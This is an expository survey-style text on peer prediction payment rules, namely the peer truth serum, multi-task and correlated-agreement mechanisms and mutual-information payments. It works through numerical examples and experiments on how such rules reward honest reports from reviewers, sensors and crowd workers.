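An example with pollution sensors shows how PTS can reward a helpful lie when there are three possible answers. The public map gives low, medium and high pollution in a side street probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A sensor owner knows about a traffic jam that the map doesn't take into account, measures "high", and now believes a peer will report low, medium or high with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Under PTS, the owner's expected reward is 2.5 for honestly reporting "high" and 4 for reporting "medium". The lie is helpful because it raises the map's probability for "medium", which is far below the owner's estimate of 0.4.

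Faltings and colleagues contrast this with the older peer prediction method, using a quadratic score and the center's guess at the owner's posterior. They calculate that this method would reward the report "low", which would make the map worse. But they count only the payments for matching reports, and the quadratic score also depends on the forecast when the reports differ. With all payments included, the honest report "high" does best, at −0.015, compared with −0.063 for "medium" and −0.269 for "low". The older method still depends on the center's guess, but in this example the guess is good enough to make the honest report the best one, while PTS rewards a false report.

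### What uninformed agents earn

An agent who knows only R expects answer r to match with probability R[r], and a match pays C/R[r]. The expected payment from matching is therefore C for every answer, so no guess is better than another. Faltings and colleagues call a rule with this property *arbitrage-free*. If the center sets f to −C, uninformed agents earn nothing on average and have no reason to take part.

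Passengers who report their flights honestly average 1.22 before this deduction, since they expect 3.00 one time in ten and 1.02 nine times in ten. Looking is therefore worth 0.22. To compensate for $1 of effort, the center must set C to $4.50, so that a match on "bad" pays $45 and a match on "good" pays $5. The logarithmic payments of Miller and colleagues had to reach about $117 for the same purpose.

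But with f = −C, a passenger who finds no match owes the center $4.50. In 2011 Jurca and Faltings argued against negative payments in polls. The center would have to collect the money in advance, because it cannot track people down on the internet later, and the chance of a loss may keep people away. A center that avoids negative payments has to pay uninformed agents something.

### Why the payment has to be C/R

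According to Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper, PTS is the only arbitrage-free rule for minimal reports that both makes honesty an equilibrium when the agents' common prior is close to R and makes R converge to the truth when their prior is informed. The rule must do both for every way of updating beliefs that satisfies the self-predicting condition.

With two answers, the form of the payment follows in a few steps. Suppose the passengers' prior equals R. After a bad flight, a passenger must prefer to write "bad", even if the flight raises the probability they assign to a bad report only slightly above R[bad]. After a good flight, they must prefer to write "good", even if that probability falls only slightly below R[bad]. Someone who believes exactly R must therefore be indifferent between the two answers.

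Let A be what an agent gains by writing "bad" instead of "good" when the peer writes "bad", and B what it loses by doing so when the peer writes "good". Indifference means that

$$R[\text{bad}]\cdot A=R[\text{good}]\cdot B$$

If this common value is C, then A = C/R[bad] and B = C/R[good]. These are the PTS payments, and the center can add to them any amount that depends only on the peer's report.

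If a question has three or more possible answers, the proof must also show that when two reports differ, the payment cannot depend on which answer the agent gave. Faltings and colleagues show this by constructing beliefs under which any such dependence would make lying more profitable than telling the truth.

The result depends on comparing beliefs by ratio. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is larger than a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 as a ratio but smaller as a difference. If seeing a value instead raises its probability the most as a difference, a rule derived from the quadratic score works. It pays 2 − 2R[r] for a match and −2R[r] otherwise. Faltings and colleagues conjecture that this rule is unique in that setting. They also show that the PTS payment is proportional, up to a constant, to how much a report improves R as a forecast of the peer's answer under the logarithmic rule. Later payments for training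 data share this property.

### What no minimal rule can do

PTS restricts both the agents' priors and how they update them. Jurca and Faltings proved in 2011 that no minimal rule can make honesty strictly best for all priors, because passengers with different priors can arrive at the same belief after opposite experiences on their flights.

A center might accept some lies if R still converges to the truth, but the 2017 paper shows that no rule can guarantee this for arbitrary priors. Suppose R is accurate, but agents mistakenly think that it understates bad flights. If R did understate them, agents with the same beliefs would have to correct it. No rule can distinguish the two cases, so the agents also change R when it is already accurate.

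The restriction on updating is also necessary. If a signal can change beliefs in any direction, a rule that rewards honest agents whose beliefs satisfy the self-predicting condition will reward lies by agents whose beliefs don't. The 2017 results for minimal rules, where agents may update in different ways, are as follows:

| Agents' priors | Own signal is the most likely one for a peer | Own signal's probability grows by the largest factor | Beliefs can change in any way |
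|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to R | Honesty, by output agreement | Honesty, by PTS | Impossible |
| Informed, but not equal to R | Honesty, by output agreement | Convergence to the truth, by PTS | Impossible |
| Unrestricted | Honesty, by output agreement | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" here means that no minimal rule can guarantee that R converges to the truth. With two possible answers, R converges under PTS if agents have informed priors, even if those priors differ. With three or more, all agents must also have the same prior. Otherwise, agents who misjudge what their peers believe can keep replacing one answer with another, so that R never settles on the truth.

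### Tests with sensors, workers and polls

Faltings and colleagues summarise three tests of PTS or rules derived from it. The inventors of PTS took part in all of them.

The most detailed evidence concerns air pollution and comes from a simulation that used an air-quality model and real data from Strasbourg. The setting was *community sensing*, which combines measurements from sensors that different people own and is discussed in the 2014 paper *Incentive Mechanisms for Community Sensing*. An owner could save effort by inventing readings. In *Eliciting Truthful Information with the Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Radanovic and Jurca compared four strategies: reporting the real measurement, repeating what the pollution map already predicted, always reporting "low", and always reporting the least likely value. They varied from 0 to 100% the share of other agents who colluded to report the least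 likely value.

In the simulation, PTS paid significantly more for honest measurements than for invented ones, and it paid more for more accurate measurements. According to the 2017 summary, gaming the payments required a majority to collude. PTS also appeared to be better than the older scoring-rule method at rewarding measurements that correct the map, which should attract owners whose sensors add new information. The payments ranked the strategies in the right order for realistic pollution data, but the simulation couldn't test whether sensor owners would choose the best-paid strategy, because its agents were programs with fixed strategies.

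The human computation test used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who tend to let earlier answers influence later ones. For example, if the right answer to ten tasks in a row is 100, they will overestimate an eleventh whose answer is 50. Faltings and colleagues derived a bonus from PTS that pays extra for uncommon answers, and they report that it eliminated the bias. Their summary gives no sample sizes. The result also has a simpler explanation than the equilibrium theory, since a bonus for uncommon answers would push workers away from the usual answer even if they never thought about what a peer might report.

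For opinion polls, the EPFL group built a website called Swissnoise, where users predicted events such as the vote on Scottish independence and the winner of the 2014 World Cup. The group randomly assigned users to a conventional prediction market or a poll that paid according to PTS. With about 200 users and 30 events, the two methods were about equally accurate. This is encouraging, because the PTS payments never used the outcomes. But with only 30 events, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

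Faltings and colleagues expect the same accuracy for questions that will never have an outcome, such as how people would vote in a referendum that nobody plans to hold. They couldn't test this on Swissnoise, because measuring accuracy requires an outcome. Users may also predict more carefully when they know that the real result will come out, even if it doesn't affect their payment.

### Rare answers and agreement on "bad"

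A passenger who honestly reports a bad flight has a 30% chance of receiving 10 and otherwise receives nothing. A match on an answer that makes up one report in a thousand pays 1,000. Agents who dislike risk may prefer the common answer, and the center may not be able to afford such large payments.

Faltings and colleagues note that a center will often want to cap the payment, but a cap can remove the incentive to be honest. If a match on "bad" pays at most 2, a passenger with a bad flight expects 0.6 from the truth and 0.78 from writing "good". Any cap below about 2.6 makes the lie pay more. Making C smaller is safer because it reduces all payments in proportion and keeps honesty the best choice, though it also reduces the gain from looking. Jurca and Faltings suggest reducing payments as more reports come in, so that the total stays limited even if the poll never closes. They also suggest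 dropping answers that stay rare for a long time.

The high payment for "bad" creates a more serious problem. If R stays at (0.9, 0.1) and every passenger writes "bad", every report matches and earns 10, compared with an average of 1.22 when everyone is honest. A passenger who switches to "good" alone earns nothing, so everyone writing "bad" is an equilibrium. It is uninformative but pays about eight times as much as the truthful equilibrium.

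The incentive can fail even if only a few passengers coordinate. If 3% of peers always write "bad" and the rest are honest, a passenger who had a good flight expects 1.05 from writing "bad" and 0.99 from telling the truth. Manipulating PTS therefore doesn't always take a majority, though it did in the Strasbourg simulation. One person with several accounts can also match their own reports. Jurca and Faltings conjectured that no rule of this kind can prevent this without some check on identities.

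A 2008 paper proposed a minimum payment for the common answer, which makes it less attractive for small groups to collude on the rare one. But the minimum payment also makes it more attractive for everyone to give the common answer, and it can give agents whose beliefs are close to 0 or 1 an incentive to lie.

Jurca and Faltings also argued that agents eventually stop profiting from agreeing on one answer, because R is updated with their reports and the agreed answer becomes common. This can take a long time. If the record starts with 100 reviews, ten of them bad, each of the next 395 passengers who write "bad" can still earn more than 1.22. The 2017 model assumes that each agent takes part only once, so those who profit have left before the payment falls. A version for crowdsourcing instead calculates R from reports on other similar tasks in the same round, so an answer that everyone gives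 on every task is no longer rare.

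## Uninformative equilibria and payment over many tasks, 2013–2016

If all passengers write "bad" under the peer truth serum, each earns about eight times as much as an honest passenger. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which every agent chooses its report without regard to its signal and no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that every payment rule with a finite number of possible reports has at least one such equilibrium.

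The proof starts by ignoring the signals, leaving an ordinary game in which each agent picks a report and a table gives the payments. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium, though the players may have to choose at random. Suppose the agents then receive their signals but play that equilibrium anyway. Since nobody's report depends on a signal, an agent's signal contains no information about the reports that will determine its payment. The agent therefore still cannot gain by changing its strategy, so the equilibrium remains.

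The proof also covers rules that use many tasks, because an agent's answers to fifty tasks can count as one long report. A designer can therefore make uninformative equilibria unprofitable but cannot remove them. Faltings traces the single-task result to a 2005 paper by Jurca and Faltings.

With one task, one peer and two possible answers, there is always an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. If honesty is strictly best, an agent must gain by writing "bad" instead of "good" after a bad flight and lose by doing so after a good one. The flight changes only the probability that the peer writes "bad", so matching the peer must pay more than not matching, whichever answer the peer gives. If everyone always gives the answer with the higher matching payment, they earn that payment every time. Honest agents earn less on average because they sometimes fail to match. This is why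 writing "good" every time paid more than honesty under the logarithmic payments of Miller and colleagues.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, likewise note that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction. Jurca and Faltings (2009) had found a partial solution. They showed that if each payment depends on at least three other reports, a designer can make it unprofitable for everyone to give the same answer.

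### Whether people find these equilibria

Miller and colleagues had expected people to settle on honesty because they can't easily communicate or because they prefer not to lie. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014), using the 2009 payment rules on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In their game, children visit a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, or type B, where 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it is, and the clown pays according to what all the children say.

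Players read an eleven-page tutorial and had to score at least 80% on a quiz. They then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They couldn't talk to each other, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each player received $1.00 plus a bonus equal to the average payment per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50. In total, 1,988 people played 861 games, and Gao and colleagues excluded the 37 games in which a player lost their connection.

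They tested four peer prediction rules:

| Payment rule | Players | Honesty by all pays | Coordinating without regard to the sweets pays | How games ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A match on M&M's pays most | 3 | 0.91 | 1.50 for all saying M&M's | About 46% all M&M's, at most 5% honest |
| Both matches pay the same | 3 | 0.98 | 1.50 for all giving the same answer | 36% all gummy bears, under 4% honest |
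| No equilibrium in which all give the same answer | 4 | 0.90 | 1.50 for three players and 0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% coordinated, none honest |
| Giving the same answer pays little | 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 for all giving the same answer | Under 2% all M&M's, none honest |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. A third of the players used this strategy from the start, and another third switched to it. The second rule, output agreement, gave players no financial reason to prefer one answer, but players wrote in the exit survey that they had coordinated on gummy bears because 55% of the sweets were gummy bears.

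The other two rules kept players away from the uninformative equilibria but didn't make them honest. Under the third, more than half of the players reported almost at random, claiming M&M's 54% of the time when they had received them and 42% of the time when they had not. Gao and colleagues suggest that the payment table may have been too complicated for players to settle on a strategy.

In a fifth group, each player received a flat 0.90 per round, and two-thirds were honest throughout. These players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the difference may not be due to payment alone. Honesty also took no effort in this game, since the sweet appeared on the screen, whereas an annotator has to study the scan. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour, and may be better suited to cases where honesty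 takes much more.

The experiment shows that ordinary people can find uninformative equilibria when they have twenty rounds with the same partners and can see what the others claimed. A traveller who reviews one hotel has much less chance to learn them. But crowdsourcing workers label many similar images in a row, and they can talk to each other in forums.

### Subtracting agreement by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the fact that crowdsourcing workers do many tasks. They had in mind jobs such as peer grading in large online courses, where each student can grade only a few assignments, so the center gets only a few reports on each one.

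When two agents agree on a task, they may both have looked at it, or they may both give the same answer to every task. Comparing their answers to different tasks helps to distinguish these cases. Agents who look at the tasks agree more often when their answers are to the same task than when they are to different tasks, while agents who always give the same answer agree equally often in both comparisons.

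In the simplest version, the center picks a *bonus task* that both agents have answered and two *penalty tasks*, one answered by the agent and a different one answered by the peer. If the agent's reports on the bonus and penalty tasks are x and x′, and the peer's are y and y′, the agent receives

$$\mathbf 1[x=y]-\mathbf 1[x'=y']$$

where **1**[ ] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The center can also use more penalty tasks and subtract the rate of agreement that the two agents' answer frequencies would produce by chance.

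Suppose that two annotators label scans as "benign" or "malignant", that half of the scans are malignant, and that each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the other given the truth. They agree on the same scan if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On two different scans, they agree half the time. The expected payments are:

| Strategies | Agreement on the bonus task | Agreement on the penalty tasks | Payment |
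|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always write "benign" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One writes "benign", the other is honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One flips its labels, the other is honest | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

Under output agreement, two annotators who always write "benign" would earn 1 and honest ones 0.68. Subtracting the penalty reverses the order. (If both annotators flip their labels they earn 0.18 again, because a relabelling that everyone shares preserves every agreement.)

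More generally, if the two agents are right with probabilities p and q, and a share h of the scans is malignant, honesty pays

$$2\,(2p-1)(2q-1)\,h(1-h)$$

Dasgupta and Ghosh omit the factor 2 in the last lines of one calculation, which would give 0.09 in the example instead of 0.18. The payment rises with the agent's own accuracy, so it rewards effort as well as honesty. An annotator who improves from 80% to 90% against the same peer earns 0.24 instead of 0.18. But the payment shrinks when one label is rare. If only 5% of the scans are malignant, two honest annotators each earn 0.034, so the center must multiply payments by about five to keep the same incentive.

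Doing no work is still an equilibrium, as Waggoner and Chen proved it must be. An annotator whose peers never look at the scans earns 0 with or without looking, so has no reason to look. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that the center can eliminate this equilibrium by mixing in a few trusted agents, such as teaching assistants, without needing to know which reports are theirs. The fewer trusted agents there are, the more the center has to pay. Suppose that a peer is a trusted agent with probability 0.05, that the trusted agents are also right 80% of the time, and that all other agents are idle. Looking then earns 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009. If looking takes effort worth 10 cents, the center must multiply the payments by more than $11, compared with $0.56 when everyone else is honest.

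### The peer truth serum for crowdsourcing

Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism is for tasks with two possible answers. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, extended the idea to any number of answers with the *peer truth serum for crowdsourcing* (PTSC). They kept the payment rule of PTS and changed where R comes from. The center now computes R[x] as the share of answer x among the reports on all tasks in the batch, leaving out the agent's own report. An agent who reports x while a peer on the same task reports y receives

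$$\tau(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\left(\dfrac{1}{R[x]}-1\right) & \text{if } x=y\\[6pt] -\alpha & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where α is a positive constant. The center no longer needs a published record that matches the agents' priors, and different agents can have different priors.

To use PTSC for reviews, a travel site would need reviews of many airlines that passengers cannot tell apart in advance. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one airline in nine is in trouble and 50% of its flights are bad, compared with 5% for the others. If everyone is honest, 10% of all reviews are bad, so R[bad] is 0.1. With α = 1, each expected payment is 1 less than under PTS, and an honest reviewer earns 0.22 on average.

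If everyone writes "bad" about every airline, all reports match, but R[bad] is 1, so a match pays 1/1 − 1 = 0. Under PTS, with R fixed at its old value and the same deduction of 1, each passenger would have earned 9.

The comparison with other airlines is essential. If all the reviews were about a single sound airline, R[bad] would be 0.05, and a peer would also write "bad" with probability 0.05. Honest passengers would then earn nothing on average, because matches would be no more common than R implies.

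PTSC is also less sensitive to peers who coordinate. Under PTS, a passenger who had a good flight does better by lying if 3% of peers always write "bad". Under PTSC, honesty is still the best reply even when 90% of peers always write "bad", because their reports raise R[bad] along with the chance of a match. But the average gain from honesty then falls from 0.22 to 0.024, so the center would have to pay about nine times as much to compensate for the same effort.

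Agents could also try cleverer schemes, such as merging two answers into one. Radanovic and colleagues show that no scheme of this kind beats honesty if the self-predicting condition holds. When all agents follow a common scheme, an agent with signal x who reports y expects

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\sum_z \sigma(y\mid z)\Pr[z\mid x]}{\sum_z \sigma(y\mid z)\Pr[z]}-1\right)$$

where σ(y | z) is the probability that the scheme turns signal z into report y. The fraction is a weighted average of the factors Pr[z | x]/Pr[z], by which seeing x changes the probability of each signal z. An average cannot exceed its largest term, and under the self-predicting condition the largest term belongs to x itself. That term is exactly what an honest agent gets when everyone is honest.

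Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment doesn't have this protection when there are more than two answers. Suppose that annotators can label a scan "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", which they do for 50%, 25% and 25% of scans. They often disagree about the last two, so a peer's label has these probabilities:

| Agent's label | Peer: benign | Peer: suspicious | Peer: malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
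| Suspicious | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Malignant | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

If the center pays annotators for their rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, honest annotators earn 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. If they all write "malignant" for suspicious scans too, they earn 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and the center can no longer tell suspicious scans from malignant ones. Under PTSC with α = 1, annotators earn 0.70 if they are honest and 0.60 if they all merge the labels.

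### Small batches

The calculations so far assume a large batch. In a small batch, nobody else may have given answer x, which would make R[x] zero and 1/R[x] undefined. One task with very many reports could also dominate the frequencies. Radanovic and colleagues propose a robust version for these cases. The center draws one report from each of n tasks, including the peer's report on the shared task, and computes R from these n reports. The payment is unchanged, except that an agent whose answer doesn't appear in the sample receives 0.

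An agent who hasn't looked at the task still earns nothing on average. If k of the n sampled reports are x, the peer's report is as likely as any other to be one of those k, so the chance of a match is k/n, which is R[x]. If the center instead charged α whenever an answer was missing from the sample, guessing a common answer would pay better than guessing a rare one.

The robust version multiplies the expected payment for reporting x by the probability that at least one of the other n − 1 sampled reports is also x. For "bad" in the airline example, this probability is 0.61 with ten airlines and 0.95 with thirty. With ten airlines, honest reporting therefore earns 0.14 on average instead of 0.22.

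When n is 2, the robust version pays the same on average as Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, so it also gives agents an incentive to merge similar answers. Larger batches reduce this incentive. Radanovic and colleagues give a condition on batch size that guarantees that honesty pays most, and seven tasks are enough to meet it in the example with three labels. If the rarest answer makes up only 5% of reports, the center may need far more tasks. With 10 tasks, the condition then holds only if a signal multiplies the probability of any other answer by at most 19% of the factor by which it multiplies the probability of the matching answer. With 100 tasks, the limit is 96%.

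The center must also choose α without knowing how much pay would make the effort worthwhile to workers. Radanovic and colleagues suggest asking each worker to name the α they would need. The center then sets a single α, chosen so that a given share of workers asked for more, and admits only those who asked for less. This works only if workers don't collude by sharing their payments.

### What agents must not be able to tell apart

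All of these rules assume that agents can distinguish the tasks only by doing the work. Suppose the scans have numbered files, and the annotators agree to write "malignant" for odd numbers and "benign" for even ones. Their reports always match on the same scan and match half the time on different scans. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 0.50 instead of 0.18, and PTSC pays them 1 instead of 0.36. The file number is a signal that agents can observe with little effort and use to make their reports agree without doing the work. Radanovic and colleagues warn of such schemes but believe that most crowdsourcing tasks are similar enough on the surface to avoid them.

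Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule also requires that agents cannot tell bonus tasks from penalty tasks. In the airline example, the rule pays honest passengers 0.86 − 0.82 = 0.04. A passenger who could tell them apart could write "good" on the bonus task and "bad" on the penalty task without paying attention to either flight, and would earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 against an honest peer.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prevent this by using each of an agent's reports equally often in both roles. An agent who sees x and reports y then expects that report to contribute Pr[y | x] − Pr[y]. With two possible answers, this difference is largest when the agent reports truthfully. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, even if agents may treat each task differently, as long as agents don't know who their peers are and cannot tell on which tasks their peers will be less accurate.

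However, their proof that no other equilibrium pays more than honesty relies on the stronger assumption that each agent uses the same strategy on every task. This allows an agent to be lazy at random but not to be lazy only on particular tasks. Faltings considers the assumption reasonable for sensors and other programs but not for people who write reviews, who may care about one hotel and not another.

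PTSC needs only one report from each agent, so an agent has no penalty task to manipulate. If a worker does several tasks, Radanovic and colleagues split the tasks into batches so that the worker appears only once in each. Faltings writes that Zhang and Schoenebeck observed in 2023 that the older kind of rule also works without a second report from the agent, if it compares the agent's report on the bonus task with a peer's report on a different task. The robust version of PTSC already had this form when n is 2.

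### Tests with sensors and student graders

Radanovic and colleagues first tested PTSC in a simulation with nitrogen dioxide levels at 116 places in Strasbourg, recorded hourly for four weeks and sorted into four categories. With α = 10, sensors earned an average of 6.78 when they reported truthfully, 2.32 when all merged the four categories into two, 0.07 when all reported at random, and 0 when all reported "low".

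The simulation also shows that random reports can earn more when tasks are not alike. When each sensor stayed in one place, one location paid an average of 26.8 for random reports, because the frequencies for the whole city were a poor guide to what a sensor's peer would report. When the sensors moved to random locations every hour, the highest average for random reports was 3.7. The simulation had an advantage over a real center because it chose each sensor's peer by comparing the true pollution levels, which a real center wouldn't know.

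In the second test, students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL graded each other's answers to three programming quizzes and earned bonus points towards their own grades. They had the correct solutions, so the main question was whether they would grade carefully. Radanovic and colleagues split them into three groups and rewarded one by PTSC, one by output agreement and one with a fixed number of points, switching the methods between groups after each quiz. A tutorial explained the reward rule to the students. The teaching assistants' grades were treated as correct.

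In the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and the error rates didn't differ significantly between the methods. For the third quiz, Radanovic and colleagues raised the number to ten, with these results:

| Payment | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| PTSC | 16 | 6.88% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.48% |
| Fixed | 14 | 11.98% |

The p-values were 0.026 for PTSC against output agreement and 0.0497 for PTSC against fixed pay. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is weak. Neither would pass a standard correction for two comparisons, let alone for three quizzes, and with about 15 students per group, a few careful graders could account for the difference. Radanovic and colleagues made the third quiz longer to measure each student's accuracy better, and it may have done so, but they report no repeat of it.

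The classroom payment rule also differed from the one in the theorems. Radanovic and colleagues added α to every payment so that nobody could lose points, and they capped each student's total at the amount the fixed group received. A student who expected to reach the cap had less reason to be careful with the remaining grades.

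## Correlated agreement and information measures, 2016–2021

Annotators who often confuse "suspicious" with "malignant" earn more under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule if they all merge the two labels. The peer truth serum for crowdsourcing (PTSC) removes this incentive, but only under the self-predicting condition and with a large enough batch. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) introduced *correlated agreement*, a rule that changes which pairs of reports count as a match. It removes the incentive for any pattern of confusion, with as few as two agents and three tasks.

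### The delta matrix

The center first needs to know which signals tend to occur together. The *delta matrix* has one entry for each pair of signals i and j:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\Pr[i,j]-\Pr[i]\,\Pr[j]$$

The first term is the probability that two agents receive i and j on the same task, and the second is the probability that they receive them on two different tasks. For example, two annotators label the same scan "suspicious" and "malignant" with probability 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875. On different scans the probability is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the entry is 0.025. The full matrix for the earlier example is:

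| | Peer: benign | Peer: suspicious | Peer: malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.150 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Suspicious | −0.075 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Malignant | −0.075 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Every row and column adds up to zero, because the two terms in the definition have the same total in each row and column.

Correlated agreement gives a pair of reports a score S of 1 if the pair's entry in the matrix is positive and 0 otherwise. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the payment is the score on the bonus task minus the score on the penalty tasks, S(x, y) − S(x′, y′). "Suspicious" and "malignant" now count as a match. The center needs to know only the signs of the entries.

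If an agent turns signal i into the report F(i), and its peer turns signal j into G(j), the expected payment is

$$\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}\,S(F(i),G(j))$$

When both are honest, this is the sum of the positive entries, or 0.30 in the example. Exact matching, which scores only identical labels, rewards different behaviour:

| Strategies | Exact matching | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.25 | 0.30 |
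| Both write "malignant" for suspicious scans | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One merges the labels this way, the other is honest | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Both swap "benign" and "malignant" | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Both always write "malignant" | 0 | 0 |

The proof that honesty pays takes two steps.

1. Whatever the agents do, the rule multiplies each entry of the matrix by 0 or 1. The sum is largest when every positive entry gets a 1 and every negative entry a 0, which is what honesty achieves. No other strategies can therefore pay more. (A strategy that involves chance earns an average of what strategies without chance earn, so it cannot pay more either.)

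2. If an agent always gives the same report r, its score depends only on what its peer does. The payment is then the sum over j of S(r, G(j)) times the total of column j, and every column total is zero. Honesty earns a positive amount as long as the signals are correlated at all.

### Informed and strongly truthful

Shnayder and colleagues call a rule *informed truthful* if agents earn at least as much when all are honest as under any other set of strategies, and strictly more than under any set in which someone ignores their signals. A rule is *strongly truthful* if agents earn strictly more when all are honest than under any other set of strategies, except those in which all agents apply the same relabelling. Correlated agreement is always informed truthful. It isn't strongly truthful in the scan example, because agents earn the same by merging the labels as by being honest.

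Shnayder and colleagues consider this good enough in practice, since an agent who has done the work has no reason to lie about the result. But they model effort as all or nothing. If an annotator can see at a glance that a scan isn't benign but needs a second look to tell "suspicious" from "malignant", correlated agreement pays nothing for the second look. PTSC does, because annotators earn less if they all merge those two labels.

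The tie arises because the rows for "suspicious" and "malignant" have the same signs. This is hard to avoid with three labels. Suppose the matrix is symmetric and each label is positively correlated with itself. If two different labels are also positively correlated, the third entry in each of their rows must be negative for the row to add up to zero, so the two rows have the same signs. With more labels, the signs may differ. For example, if graders rate essays from 1 to 5 and tend to be off by at most one point, a 1 is positively correlated with 1 and 2, while a 2 is also positively correlated with 3.

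A different table of scores cannot break the tie in the scan example. Let D be the total score for the two exact matches (suspicious–suspicious and malignant–malignant) minus the total score for the two mismatches between these labels. If one annotator swaps the two labels while the other is honest, the payment falls by 0.025D, so honesty pays more only if D is positive. Both annotators could instead merge the two labels, writing either "suspicious" for both or "malignant" for both. The average payment across these two schemes is 0.025D more than the payment for honesty, so if D is positive, at least one of them pays more than honesty.

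Shnayder and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for a family of three-label matrices, even if the center knows the exact probabilities. Their result covers rules with a fixed table of scores. It does not cover PTSC, because PTSC's payment for a match depends on how often agents use each label.

To see how common such cases are, they examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given each other, on 104 questions with at most five possible grades. Exact matching is strongly truthful if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely for a peer. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Correlated agreement was strongly truthful for roughly half of the 104 questions, leaving aside some cases in which two agents can relabel their answers in different ways without losing money. The matrices came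 from the grades students gave, so the analysis assumes that those grades were close to the students' honest opinions.

### The relabelling that everyone shares

Strong truthfulness makes an exception for shared relabellings because a center without outside knowledge cannot rule them out. Suppose that in one world 10% of flights are bad and all passengers review them honestly, while in a second world 90% are bad and all passengers swap the words "good" and "bad". The center receives the same reviews with the same probabilities in both worlds, so any rule must pay the same on average. Swapping in the first world likewise produces the same reviews as honesty in the second. A rule that pays more for honesty than for swapping in the first world must therefore pay more for swapping in the second.

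*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proved this for any number of answers and any rule that doesn't use knowledge of the agents' priors. Correlations alone don't help, since the delta matrix for the airline is the same in both worlds, with 0.02 on the diagonal and −0.02 elsewhere.

Knowing the signs of the matrix in advance can help when there are more than two labels. Correlated agreement paid only 0.10 when both annotators swapped "benign" and "malignant", because the center knew that "suspicious" goes with "malignant". If it had estimated the signs from the swapped reports, it would have concluded that "suspicious" goes with "benign" and paid the full 0.30. Neither version lowers the payment when both annotators swap "suspicious" and "malignant".

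Kong and Schoenebeck are not very worried about relabelling, since it seems unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as honest reporting. Their argument is reasonable for travellers, who would have to agree on a relabelling and would gain nothing from it. It is weaker when someone wants to corrupt the data, such as a federated learning client that flips its labels. To rule out a relabelling, the center needs some knowledge from outside the reports, such as a few verified answers or knowing that most flights are good.

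### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck also found a common explanation for many of these rules. Suppose the center could pay each agent the mutual information between its reports and those of a peer:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}\Pr[x,y]\,\ln\frac{\Pr[x,y]}{\Pr[x]\Pr[y]}$$

For two honest passengers on the same airline, this is

$$0.83\ln\frac{0.83}{0.81}+2\times0.07\ln\frac{0.07}{0.09}+0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.01}\approx0.018$$

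The value, 0.018, is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is also a difference in forecasting scores. If the center uses the logarithmic rule to score a passenger's forecast of a peer's review, the passenger's average score is 0.018 higher when the forecast takes their own flight into account.

An agent produces its report from its signal without seeing the peer's report, so by the data processing inequality it can't raise the mutual information between the two reports by misreporting. If a passenger writes "good" after half of their bad flights, the mutual information with an honest peer's report drops from 0.018 to 0.008.

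The argument holds whatever the peer does, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Under correlated agreement, honesty is guaranteed to be the best choice only if the peer is honest. The same inequality applies to the peer's reports, so no combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest. An agent who lies can lower its peers' payments but never raise them.

This kind of dominance has two limitations. If the peer ignores its signals, the payment is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to work. Also, if one agent alone relabels its reports, this does not lower its payment, because relabelling destroys no information. A passenger who always swaps "good" and "bad" still earns 0.018, whereas under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule the swap would change the passenger's payment from 0.04 to −0.04. Paying for mutual information ensures that the reports contain what the agent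 knows, but the center may still have to work out what the labels mean.

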